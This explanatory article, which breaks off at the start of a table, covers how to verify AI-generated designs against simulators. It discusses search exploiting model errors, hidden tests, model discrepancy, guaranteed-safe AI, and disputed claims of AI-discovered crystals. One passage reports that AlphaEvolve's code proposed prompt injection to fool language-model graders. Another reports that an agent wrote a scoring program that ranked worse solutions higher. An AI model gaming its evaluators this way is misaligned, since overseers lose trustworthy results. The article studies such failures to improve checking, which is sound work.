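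Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) demonstrated a similar effect with drug molecules in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*. They optimised molecules against a learned model of biological activity, then compared the scores with those from two control models that the search did not use. One control had the same training data but a different random start, and the other had different data. As the search went on, the molecules' scores rose much further on the model guiding the search than on the controls. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, attributed the gap to weaknesses in the predictive models rather than to the search, and found that more suitable models could avoid it. The two findings are compatible, since a search can only exploit errors that the predictive model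 has.

### Testing the winner again

The easiest precaution is to read the notes and comments the generator wrote as it worked. In the guard puzzle, AlphaEvolve's code contained comments identifying the cheap models as the main obstacle and then proposing "prompt injection", text that overrides a language model's instructions. Anyone who read those comments would have known why the score rose. Ganesan requires every agent to submit a lab notebook with its solution. Such notes can be incomplete or wrong, so his system also independently records which tools the agent used. Clean notes are only weak evidence that a design is sound, because a search can benefit from a fault that neither people nor the generator have detected.

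Exact recomputation removes rounding errors. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for a better bound on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. The researchers then rounded the solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything from those. Logarithms are rarely exact fractions, so the researchers replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, choosing the side that could not make the result look better than it was.

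A rigorous result is often a little worse than the first estimate. Georgiev and colleagues looked for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 and can guarantee at least 1.81. Even the guaranteed volume exceeds their estimate of 1.77 for the better of two earlier shapes. For a bracket, the closest equivalent to this guarantee is a simulation with a much finer mesh in a verified solver, which reduces only the numerical error.

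The checker can also change the winning design slightly and run it again. Making the bracket's 23 mm arm 0.1 mm thinner should raise a stress of 180 MPa by about 1.6 MPa. A jump to 260 MPa would suggest that the original result depended on an accident of the mesh. Shifting the test points works the same way, and the function above fails when tested at 0.05. But some good designs, such as a part tuned to vibrate at one frequency, really are sensitive to small changes. Rejecting them for that reason alone would be a false rejection, although a workshop may still be unable to make them accurately enough. The test also misses any error that affects all similar designs equally.

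Another option is to limit how many designs the generator tries, but this helps only a little. Going from 1,000 designs to 100 reduces the lead that the best design gains by luck only from 3.2 to 2.5 standard deviations of the simulator's error, and it gives up some real improvement. It is usually better to record the number of designs tried and require a larger margin. If 100 designs all had a true stress of 195 MPa and the error had a standard deviation of 10 MPa, the lowest simulated stress would be about 170 MPa by luck alone. A simulated stress of 185 MPa after 100 attempts is therefore poor evidence that a bracket meets the limit. This calculation needs an estimate of the simulator's error, and it does not protect against a fault that makes the stress come out near zero.

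The strongest of these remedies is a second simulator, or a set of test cases, that the generator has no access to. In the example where every design has a true stress of 215 MPa, 100 attempts produce at least one pass 90% of the time. A second simulator with independent errors of the same size will accept that passing design only about 2% of the time. This protection lasts only while the second result isn't used to continue the search. If the checker sends back each design that the second simulator rejects and waits for another that passes the first, the chance that one has passed both is about 50% after 30 such designs.

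Hidden test cases need to cover everything a proposal claims. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works on grids of any size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. One program they examined was optimal for every perfect square but inconsistent for other sizes. A few hidden grids of other sizes would have revealed this.

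Ganesan combines several of these measures. When his system runs without human help, one agent tries to trick the scoring program before the search begins. After the search, another agent that has never seen the scoring program writes its own and recomputes the result. The final score comes from hidden data where such data exists. Problems with an exact test have no hidden data, so the "private" score comes from running the same program again, which cannot reveal a fault in that program. In one of three such runs, an agent had written a score that ranked worse solutions higher, and none of the checks caught it. Two programs can agree on a solution's value even when the scoring is wrong about whether a higher value is better.

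Independent simulators can also share an assumption. According to the bracket's requirements, the steel frame behind it does not bend. If two teams write separate solvers and both therefore hold the bolt holes fixed, the solvers will agree closely on the stress, even if the real frame bends and shifts most of the load onto two of the four bolts.

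## Recognising a proposal that the simulator does not cover

A feasibility check is weakest when its simulator leaves out the effect that decides whether the proposal works. For example, a simulation of a bracket might leave out the bending of the steel frame behind it. The simulator usually still returns a complete and plausible result.

Suppose an AI system designs an air-cooled plate for a computer chip. The plate is 0.1 mm thick and has thousands of parallel slits, each 1 micrometre (0.001 mm) wide. A small pump pushes air through them with a pressure difference of 10,000 pascals, about a tenth of an atmosphere. To carry away the chip's heat, the air must flow through the slits at an average speed of at least 0.5 metres per second. The design can fall outside the simulator's coverage in four ways.

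| What is missing | In the cooling plate | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in this range | The developers compared the solver with measurements up to 60 °C, but the chip runs at 80 °C | Measurements at 80 °C |
| Some of the physics | The equations assume that air stands still at the walls of the slits | Different equations |
| A stage of the product's life | Nobody modelled how to cut the slits or keep dust out of them | A trial of manufacture and upkeep |
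| A response from surroundings or people | The chip speeds up when it is cool, and then produces more heat | A model that includes the response |

As with the resin in the water tank, the solver returns a smooth result in all four cases, even though its equations have no term for dust or for the chip's speed control. Some programs warn the user when an input is out of range, but only if a programmer has entered that range.

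Leaving a stage such as manufacturing out of a simulation can matter as much as leaving out physics. For example, the flow through a narrow slit grows roughly with the cube of its width, so slits designed to be 1 micrometre wide but made 0.9 micrometres wide carry about a quarter less air. Similarly, a calculation that a new crystal is stable does not show that anyone can make it.

People's responses to a proposal are difficult to account for because they may begin only after it is in use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. Its record may no longer apply if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Economists call the same problem in policy models the Lucas critique.

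### Air in a one-micrometre slit

The usual flow equations treat air as a continuous substance whose speed is zero at a wall. This "no-slip" condition works when air molecules collide with each other much more often than with the walls. At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, a molecule travels about 68 nanometres between collisions, a distance called the mean free path. The Knudsen number compares it with the width of the slit:

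Kn = 68 nm / 1,000 nm ≈ 0.07.

The no-slip equations begin to fail at a Knudsen number of about 0.01. Above that, the air slides noticeably along the walls.

A solver that uses the no-slip condition still converges. For a slit of width H in a plate of thickness L, with pressure difference Δp and air viscosity μ, it approaches the exact solution for the average speed:

u = H²Δp / (12μL) = (10⁻⁶)² × 10⁴ / (12 × 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.45 metres per second.

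The plate therefore fails its criterion of 0.5. The result passes the usual tests of a good run, because as much air leaves the slit as enters it and refining the mesh barely changes the speed. But refining the mesh only brings the solver closer to the solution of its equations, which are the wrong ones for this case.

The standard correction for slip multiplies the flow by 1 + 6 Kn, which is 1.41 here. This raises the speed to about 0.63 metres per second and the plate passes, so the original verdict was a false rejection. Both speeds ignore the effect of heat on the air, which would lower them slightly but wouldn't change either verdict. If the same slit were a gap in a seal, the no-slip solver would underestimate the leak by 29% and could cause a false pass. A checker therefore can't assume that leaving out an effect makes the result cautious.

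The threshold of 0.01 is not a sharp boundary, because the no-slip calculation already underestimates the flow by about 6% there. An error of that size does not matter if the design has a margin of 50%, but it can decide whether the design is feasible if the margin is 2%. The correction becomes unreliable above a Knudsen number of about 0.1. At a tenth of atmospheric pressure the mean free path is ten times longer, so the same slit has a Knudsen number of 0.7 and the checker needs a method that follows the molecules themselves.

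### Why measurements elsewhere may not help

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a widely used way of describing the gap between simulators and reality:

measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here x stands for the conditions, such as the width of the slit, and θ for constants that are not known exactly, such as the viscosity of the air. δ(x) is the *model discrepancy*, the error that remains even when θ has its true value. It can vary with the conditions.

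Suppose the solver's developers validated it on wider slits, with flow measurements accurate to about 2%.

| Slit width | How far the real flow exceeds the no-slip result | What the developers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 micrometres | 0.4% | Agreement |
| 50 micrometres | 0.8% | Agreement |
| 20 micrometres | 2% | Agreement, just about |
| 1 micrometre | 41% | Nothing, because they did not measure it |

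These data fit both a constant discrepancy of 1% and one that doubles whenever the width halves. At 1 micrometre, the discrepancy would be 1% in the first case and about 40% in the second. More measurements between 20 and 100 micrometres could rule out the constant discrepancy, but infinitely many other curves would still fit the data in that range and differ at 1 micrometre. To choose among them, the checker needs to know how air behaves in narrow gaps or to measure the flow in one.

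Tuning the simulator can hide the discrepancy. In a slit 10 micrometres wide, the real flow is 4% above the no-slip result. A developer who treats viscosity as adjustable can remove the difference by setting it 4% too low. The simulator then matches that measurement, but it is wrong for wide slits and still underestimates the flow at 1 micrometre by about a quarter. In 2014, Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed that ignoring the discrepancy δ can produce wrong estimates of the parameters θ, and that the calculated uncertainty in those estimates shrinks as data accumulate. Including δ helped reliably only when the analyst also had realistic information about its form, especially for predictions outside the measured range.

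### Warning signs and what they miss

Dimensionless numbers such as the Knudsen number are the easiest warning signs to check. The Mach number, for instance, is the ratio of a flow's speed to the speed of sound, and it shows when the air's compression matters. Each number covers only one effect, and the checker has to know that the effect exists. The result also depends on which length the checker uses. A channel 50 micrometres wide has a Knudsen number of about 0.001, but if it narrows to 1 micrometre at one point, the number there is 0.07.

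**Distance from the validation data** can reveal a problem that nobody has identified. The slits in the cooling plate are 20 times narrower than the narrowest one tested, which justifies a closer check. But a small distance can be misleading. Water at 99 °C and water at 101 °C are almost the same input, but at atmospheric pressure only the second boils. A combination of values can also be new even when each value is within its tested range. If engineers tested a bracket with 1,000 newtons at room temperature and with 500 newtons at 60 °C, they haven't tested it with 1,000 newtons at 60 °C. This method also can't measure the distance for a condition that nobody recorded, such as the amount of dust in the air.

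**Disagreement among models** is useful if the models make different assumptions. Ten no-slip solvers will all give about 0.45 metres per second for the cooling plate, while a solver that allows slip gives 0.63, which shows that the result depends on the slip assumption. Surrogate models with different random starts often disagree far from their training data, a sign that they may be unreliable there. But surrogates all trained on the same solver can't show what that solver omits.

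**A written list of omitted effects** takes more work. The checker estimates the size of each effect and notes whether the claim depends on it. For the cooling plate, slip changes the flow by 41%, so the model has to include it. Heat radiation removes at most about 0.04 watts per square centimetre at 80 °C, so the checker can ignore it for a chip that produces several watts. Dust could block the slits, but nobody can say how soon without data on the air and the filter, so the verdict has to mention it as an open question.

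Of these four methods, the list is the most likely to catch missing stages and responses. Comparing flow solvers, for example, will not show that dust has been left out. But the list contains only what its writers think of. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the energy a flexible deck can draw from the wind as it twists. A language model can suggest more entries, but the checker still has to estimate the size of each one.

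### A study of failures near the edge

An automated check may also become less reliable near the limits of what it can judge. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) tests a system in which a language model writes a simulation and a "Judge Agent" examines it. Before the run, the Judge checks the units, the boundary conditions, whether the numerical method will converge, and whether the equations have a single solution that changes smoothly with the inputs. After the run, it checks that the results obey conservation laws and stay within physical limits. Yang defines a class of problems for which such a system can guarantee a maximum error, and expects trouble at the edge of that class.

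Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems that they had already solved. The system succeeded on 89% of the 72 problems with the Judge and on 53% without it. On the 24 hardest, which Yang places nearest the edge, the figures were 79% and 29%. With the Judge, the system failed on eight of the 72 problems. The Judge refused five of these (three correctly), two ran out of memory, and only one produced a wrong answer.

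Yang also counted failures across 134 cases, including 12 development problems and 50 designed to cause trouble. Two wrong results went unnoticed, both at *bifurcations*, where a system can switch between different kinds of behaviour. For example, a thin column under a growing load stays straight until the load reaches a critical value, then bows to one side. Near that load, a tiny change in the inputs can change the result completely, so the guaranteed maximum error becomes too large to be useful. Yang proposes changing the inputs by 5% and flagging any result that changes by more than half, but has not tested this.

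The study is only moderately strong evidence. Yang is its sole author and founded the company that develops the system, although an independent coordinator collected the 72 problems before any of them were run, and the success criteria were already fixed. The hardest group had 24 problems, so its 79% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 93%. Only ten cases tested for results that meet the error limit but still behave wrongly. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting in one place that the Judge caught all four wrongly specified problems and in another that it catches 75%. The large difference the Judge made on the same problems is more convincing than the claim that only 1.5% of the 134 cases ended in an unnoticed wrong result.

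Even a perfect Judge of this kind would probably accept the no-slip simulation of the cooling plate, because the equations have a single stable solution, the method converges, and the numerical error is easy to bound. The Judge mainly tests whether a program solves the stated equations. The scientists compared its results with their own earlier solutions, but the two will agree if both leave out the same effect.

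### Strange designs can be well covered

A design that looks impossible may lie entirely within a simulator's domain of validity. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna described Melvin, a program that arranges virtual crystals, mirrors and other optical parts and computes the quantum state of the light that comes out. Some of its arrangements baffled physicists. Dharna and colleagues mention computer-proposed experiments in this field that people first dismissed as impossible but later work validated. In 2018 Manuel Erhard and colleagues reported an experiment based on one of Melvin's designs, which linked three photons in a way no earlier experiment had achieved.

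Only the arrangement of parts in these designs was strange. Each part worked as it would in any optics laboratory, and the program combined them using theory that physicists had tested thoroughly. By contrast, the slits in the cooling plate look like ordinary channels but are too narrow for the usual equations.

The difference is even clearer in games. The rules of Go describe the game completely, so they cover every possible move, including those that surprise experts. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake, because they had learned to play that kind of move on the third or fourth line rather than the fifth.

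The checker should therefore check whether the design uses any part or equation outside its tested range. If it doesn't, surprise is a reason to recheck the calculation, but not to return the verdict "outside what the check can judge". This applies to solvers built on tested equations. If the check uses a surrogate model trained on human designs, an unfamiliar arrangement may well be outside the training data, so the checker should run a solver instead of relying on the surrogate's prediction.

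### Can a proof give a guarantee about the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to go beyond simulation and prove that an AI system's actions will be safe. They propose three components: a *world model* that describes mathematically what the actions would cause, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the world model. The guarantee is only as good as the world model, which they require to cover every future effect that matters for the specification.

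"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind could provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws are higher still. The paper also calls for each model to come with a description of where it applies and how uncertain it is.

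If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, that is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula is correct, but the value of ε is a claim about how likely the model is to be wrong, and measurements made under conditions different from the plan's may not support it.

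Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such guarantees are achievable soon for the threats that matter most. He points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers proved properties of the software, but not that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

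Dickson's harder cases are biological. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We also lack the starting data for such a simulation. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes. Even a valid proof would not show that the user's machine is the one the proof describes. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proofs about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

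Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 °C may be vague and still always right. For a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, which means modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a body. This approach allows more false rejections in order to avoid false passes, and Ammann acknowledges that the virus check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

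This reply answers Dickson's demand for a complete simulation, but the model may still omit important effects. The bound is sound only if the model includes every way into the cell, and it covers only infection. Dickson also mentions the harm someone could do by using a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence directly into human DNA. A narrower claim can avoid much of this difficulty. One commenter on Dickson's essay points out that the original proposals included machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Proving that requires a model of the machine and a list of sequences, but no model of the human body.

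Ammann also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe backup when observations depart from the model. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. This answers a critic who commented on Ammann's reply that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Monitoring with a backup works for a power grid that has a backup controller, but not for an irreversible decision such as releasing an organism.

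The two sides disagree less about where the method fits. Ammann considers it suitable for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Another commenter asks how anyone could put sound bounds on human psychology, and Ammann's limits on the method leave that question open. Dalrymple and colleagues defend the method more generally by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

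The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), led originally by Dalrymple and now by Ammann. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. The revised plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves the £18 million for that team to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. *Safeguarded AI* also describes early international agreement on checking powerful AI systems this way as less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

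Its first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams will build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under stated assumptions, and a separate team will attack the results. Software is a good place to start because a program's text is a mathematical object, although the hardware and the attackers are not. Ammann's plan gives urgency and the speed of AI progress as reasons for the changes, so the changes don't show that world models of physical systems have failed. For climate, epidemics and economies, the plan suggests that it may be necessary to verify a model's consistency instead of its correctness. A consistent model can still leave out the effect a proposal depends on.

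## A worked case: crystals that passed the stability calculation

AI systems have proposed millions of inorganic crystals for uses such as batteries and solar cells. Nearly all of these proposals went through the same kind of simulation, which computes whether a crystal is stable. Laboratories have tried to make a small number of the crystals, so the simulation results can be compared with what the laboratories produced. In two well-known cases, the developers reported making a new material, but other chemists then concluded that the product belonged to a known family of materials.

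### How the calculation works

The standard method is *density functional theory* (DFT), which estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms from quantum mechanics. Solving the equations for all electrons at once takes far too much computation for most crystals, so DFT describes the electrons by their density, meaning how many there are around each point. The program starts with an initial guess at the density, computes the forces that would act on a single electron in it, and solves for the electrons one at a time to get a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing, then moves the atoms slightly towards lower energy and starts again. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact formula for one of its terms, so every program approximates it.

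To limit the computation, the program models a single *unit cell*, a small box of atoms that repeats endlessly in all directions. It assumes that each position in the box holds one particular element and that the temperature is absolute zero.

The energy of a crystal means little until someone compares it with the alternatives. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements. A generator proposes A₃B, and DFT gives −0.23 eV per atom. The same atoms could instead form AB and leave some pure A behind. Of every four atoms, two would be in AB and two in pure A, so the average energy would be

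(2 × −0.50 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.25 eV per atom.

The candidate lies 0.02 eV per atom, or 20 millielectronvolts (meV), above that. In a graph of energy against composition, the lines that join the lowest-energy materials form the *convex hull*, and the 20 meV is the candidate's "energy above the hull". At absolute zero, A₃B could lower its energy by splitting into materials on the hull. If its energy were −0.27 eV per atom instead of −0.23, it would be part of the hull, and later candidates would be compared with it.

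### How much 20 meV means

A crystal with an energy above the hull may still be possible to make. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it does not turn into graphite on any human timescale. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues cite a count of crystals that people have made in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026). About half lie on the computed hull, and 90% of the others are within 67 meV per atom of it. A filter that accepted only crystals on the hull would reject about half of these crystals, while one that allowed up to 67 meV per atom would keep about 95%.

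The method's error is also about as large as the gap. In 2012 Geoffroy Hautier and colleagues compared computed and measured energies for reactions in which simple oxides combine into more complex ones. The errors had a standard deviation of 24 meV per atom. Errors are larger for reactions that start from pure elements, because less of the error cancels. If that standard deviation applied to the candidate discussed earlier, the candidate would have about a 20% chance of actually being on or below the hull. A candidate computed at 20 meV below the hull would have the same chance of actually being above it.

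Temperature adds a third effect of similar size. In many crystals, two similar elements share one set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in mixed salt crystals. Chemists call this *disorder*. Heat favours it, because there are far more random arrangements than ordered ones. Above absolute zero, stability depends on the free energy, which ideal random mixing lowers by

−kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

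per shared site. Here x is the share of one element, T the temperature, and k Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin. With equal shares at 1,000 kelvin this is

0.0862 × 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 60 meV per site.

Leaving this term out can cause both kinds of error. If A and B in the example are two metals that mix at random over the same positions, mixing lowers the free energy by about 48 meV per atom at 1,000 kelvin. A random mixture that DFT places 20 meV above the hull could then be stable in the furnace but falsely rejected.

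A false pass could occur with an oxide in which magnesium and nickel, in a ratio of three to one, fill half of all positions and oxygen fills the rest. Only the metals mix, so the gain from mixing at 1,000 kelvin is 24 meV per atom. If DFT finds an ordered arrangement 15 meV per atom below the random one, the ordered crystal is more stable at absolute zero, but the random one is more stable above about 620 kelvin. Chemists often make such oxides at much higher temperatures, and once the oxide has cooled, the atoms may no longer move enough to form the ordered arrangement.

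DFT can handle disorder if someone computes many arrangements in a larger cell. A cell with 32 metal positions, 8 of them holding nickel, has about 10.5 million arrangements. Many are equivalent, and good sampling further reduces the number of calculations, but large screening projects still usually skip this step.

### What the three projects claimed

Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its search system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystals that were stable relative to the convex hull of earlier databases. Many of these competed with each other for stability, and *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of stable structures as about 380,000. The main check was DFT itself. The GNoME team also reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. These are evidence for the predictions, but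 they are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the list.

A-Lab, at Berkeley, went on to make predicted materials. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software examines the product and changes any recipe that failed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that A-Lab made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals, and had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). The ICSD holds more than 320,000 structures, mostly from measurements (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025, *Generative models for crystalline materials*).

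A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A powder scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms. In *Rietveld refinement*, software computes the pattern an assumed structure would give and adjusts the structure until the computed pattern fits the measured one. A good fit shows that the assumed structure could explain the data, but another structure might fit equally well.

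MatterGen, which Microsoft presented in January 2025, generates crystal structures with requested properties. Its developers compared the proposed crystals with three databases to check whether they were new. They also made one of the crystals, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The sample was a disordered version of the predicted crystal. Its bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, was within 20% of the predicted value.

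### A-Lab's products, examined again

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through all 43 products. A-Lab had classed 36 as successes, meaning the target made up more than half of the product by weight, and the other seven as partial successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36, and several problems with some samples.

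| Problem | Samples out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray data is too poor to show anything | 18 | KMn₃O₆ |
| A-Lab fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

They concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. The case of Mg₃NiO₄ shows how they argued. The Materials Project predicted an ordered crystal, whose X-ray pattern should include a peak near 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms shifts steadily from 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for the first to 4.1718 for the second. The sample's spacing was 4.2031, so its share of nickel was about

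(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 26%.

The recipe contained 25%. The robots had evidently made the intended mixture, but it was a disordered member of a series that chemists have studied for years.

In other samples, X-rays could not show whether the metal atoms were ordered as predicted. Five of the targets were lead-antimony oxides in which a second metal takes some of the antimony's positions. In one of them that metal is tin, which has 50 electrons to antimony's 51 and scatters X-rays almost identically. The ordered and disordered versions have nearly the same pattern, so a good fit to the predicted crystal is no evidence of order. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data equally well with known substances. Disordered versions of all five targets have been in the literature since the 1980s.

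The reassessment has weaknesses too. Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from published plots, and they do not claim that their fits are final. Jakob and colleagues later pointed out that Leeman's team had also counted one failed synthesis, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, as a success. These faults hardly affect the Mg₃NiO₄ case, because a missing peak is visible even in a plot.

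The A-Lab team has since corrected its paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and they have removed "novel" from the title. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the result. They confirm 36 of the 40 and call four inconclusive. The success rate falls from 41 of 58, or 71%, to 36 of 57, or 63%.

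The correction concedes the point about novelty but not the charge that A-Lab misidentified most of its products. Part of the remaining disagreement may be about what counts as the target. The original paper stated that the researchers had fitted a disordered version of the predicted structure where they suspected disorder. Someone who accepts that version as the target can count Mg₃NiO₄ as a success, because the robots produced the right composition in the right general structure. But someone testing the stability calculation would count it as a failure, because the calculation was for the ordered crystal.

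### How many predictions would be disordered?

Two thirds of A-Lab's 36 successes had the disorder problem. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) estimated the proportion for whole databases. They trained a classifier on about 71,000 ICSD entries to predict, from the chemical formula alone, whether two elements share a site. It was right for 90% of the entries it had not seen, compared with 65% for always guessing "ordered".

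They then applied it at two settings, a balanced one and a stricter one that wrongly flags fewer than 5% of ordered ICSD compounds.

| Collection | Share disordered |
|---|---|
| ICSD entries used for training and testing (measured) | 35% |
| Materials Project, entries not in the ICSD (predicted) | 39–47% |
| GNoME (predicted) | 80–84% |

The GNoME figure is a surrogate model's estimate for compounds outside its training range. These compounds contain more elements, in unusual combinations, and Jakob and colleagues warn that this makes the result considerably less certain. The range of 80 to 84% reflects only the difference between the two settings, not this uncertainty.

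They report two small tests of the classifier on predicted materials. In the first, it flagged 16 of the 23 A-Lab compounds with known disordered versions. The second used 10 random GNoME entries that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri had examined by hand. They had found signs of artificial order in all 10, and the classifier flagged 9. Both tests include only compounds that are probably disordered, so they measure how often the classifier misses disorder, but not how often it wrongly flags ordered compounds among GNoME's proposals. If it often does, the 80% figure is too high. But the classifier also ignores crystals in which some positions are randomly empty, which would make the figure too low.

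A high share in GNoME has a plausible explanation. Its search looked for crystals missing from the existing computed databases, which started from the ordered part of the ICSD. Known ordered crystals therefore counted as already known, but known disordered ones were absent, so an ordered version of one looked like a discovery. As with the repair loops described earlier, a search tends to favor candidates in the places where its reference is wrong.

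The University of Bayreuth's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025), a press release about the study, warns that most materials in the GNoME database could behave markedly differently from the predictions. The paper itself is milder and notes that the ordered crystal can still give a rough estimate of a disordered material's properties. Sometimes it cannot, as when one screening project picked LiMoN₂ as a promising superconductor and the researchers later found that disorder destroys the useful property.

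### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

MatterGen's developers discussed disorder in their paper and reported that their sample was disordered. Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that they still missed a known material. An oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium and the same structure as the sample appeared in the literature in 1971. The reference data that the developers used to check for novelty include this oxide, and the training data contain three artificially ordered versions of it.

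The predicted compound has one tantalum atom for every two of chromium, so tantalum should fill 33% of its metal positions, compared with 50% in the known compound. Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray data and found about 43%, which is between the two. The original fit had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated composition. The new fit matches the data better and gives 10% leftover chromium oxide instead of 2%. But it needs a correction for the instrument, whose details are not published, and Juelsholt suggests measuring the sample again.

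Even the predicted ratio would be one more composition in a series of mixtures that chemists already knew. Whether such a composition counts as a new material is partly a matter of definition, and Recatala-Gomez and colleagues, writing in the same year, still describe TaCr₂O₆ as the first discovery of a new material with generative AI. A new composition could be valuable if it had better properties than its neighbours, but this sample's bulk modulus was worse, at 169 gigapascals compared with 181 for the known compound.

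Juelsholt did not contact MatterGen's developers before publication, so the paper contains no answer from them. The claim in its title that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset" also generalises from very little evidence. Among MatterGen's published predictions, Juelsholt could identify only TaCr₂O₆ and some iron oxides as known compounds, and the developers had already described those iron oxides as probably disordered.

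### Adding synthesis to the check

Disorder can make a product differ from the prediction. Even a stable crystal may never form, because other compounds form faster or no suitable starting materials exist. Conversely, a useful form may be overlooked because it lies too far from the computed hull. The Materials Project lists 21 forms of silicon dioxide within 10 meV of the hull, and cristobalite, a common natural form, is not among them.

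That example comes from *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a model to score how likely a laboratory is to be able to make a crystal. They started with 4.4 million computed structures. Filtering by score, then removing toxic compounds, non-oxides and expensive metals, left about 500. A language model with web search and a human expert then cut the list to 80, and the team tried to make 24. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be examined. Seven of the other 16 contained the target, which gives the reported success rate of 44%.

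The rate across all 24 attempts is 29%. The 44% figure comes from only 16 samples, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The experiment also had no comparison group of crystals chosen by stability alone, so it does not show how much the score helped. In a test on database entries, 76% of the compounds the score accepted were known to exist, compared with 53% for a rule that accepts everything within 50 meV of the hull. However, the labels in that test came from the Materials Project, and the team found that the Materials Project wrongly lists several known compounds as theoretical.

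Few of the products were new. Nine syntheses gave the target or another crystal form of it, and six of those products closely matched known structures. Of the other three, one contained only 3.3% of the target, one had already been reported in a paper, though without a full structure, and one was a different crystal form from the one intended.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested four published models of this kind on 2,673 oxides from a generative model. Nobody knows which of these oxides can be made, so the team judged the models against two thermodynamic limits instead. The first is an energy of at most 100 meV per atom above the hull. The second applies to how strongly the ingredients in the best available recipe favour the target over by-products. They set that limit, also 100 meV, using 2,495 published reactions, 92% of which fall within it.

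| Judged likely to be synthesizable by | Share of the 2,673 oxides |
|---|---|
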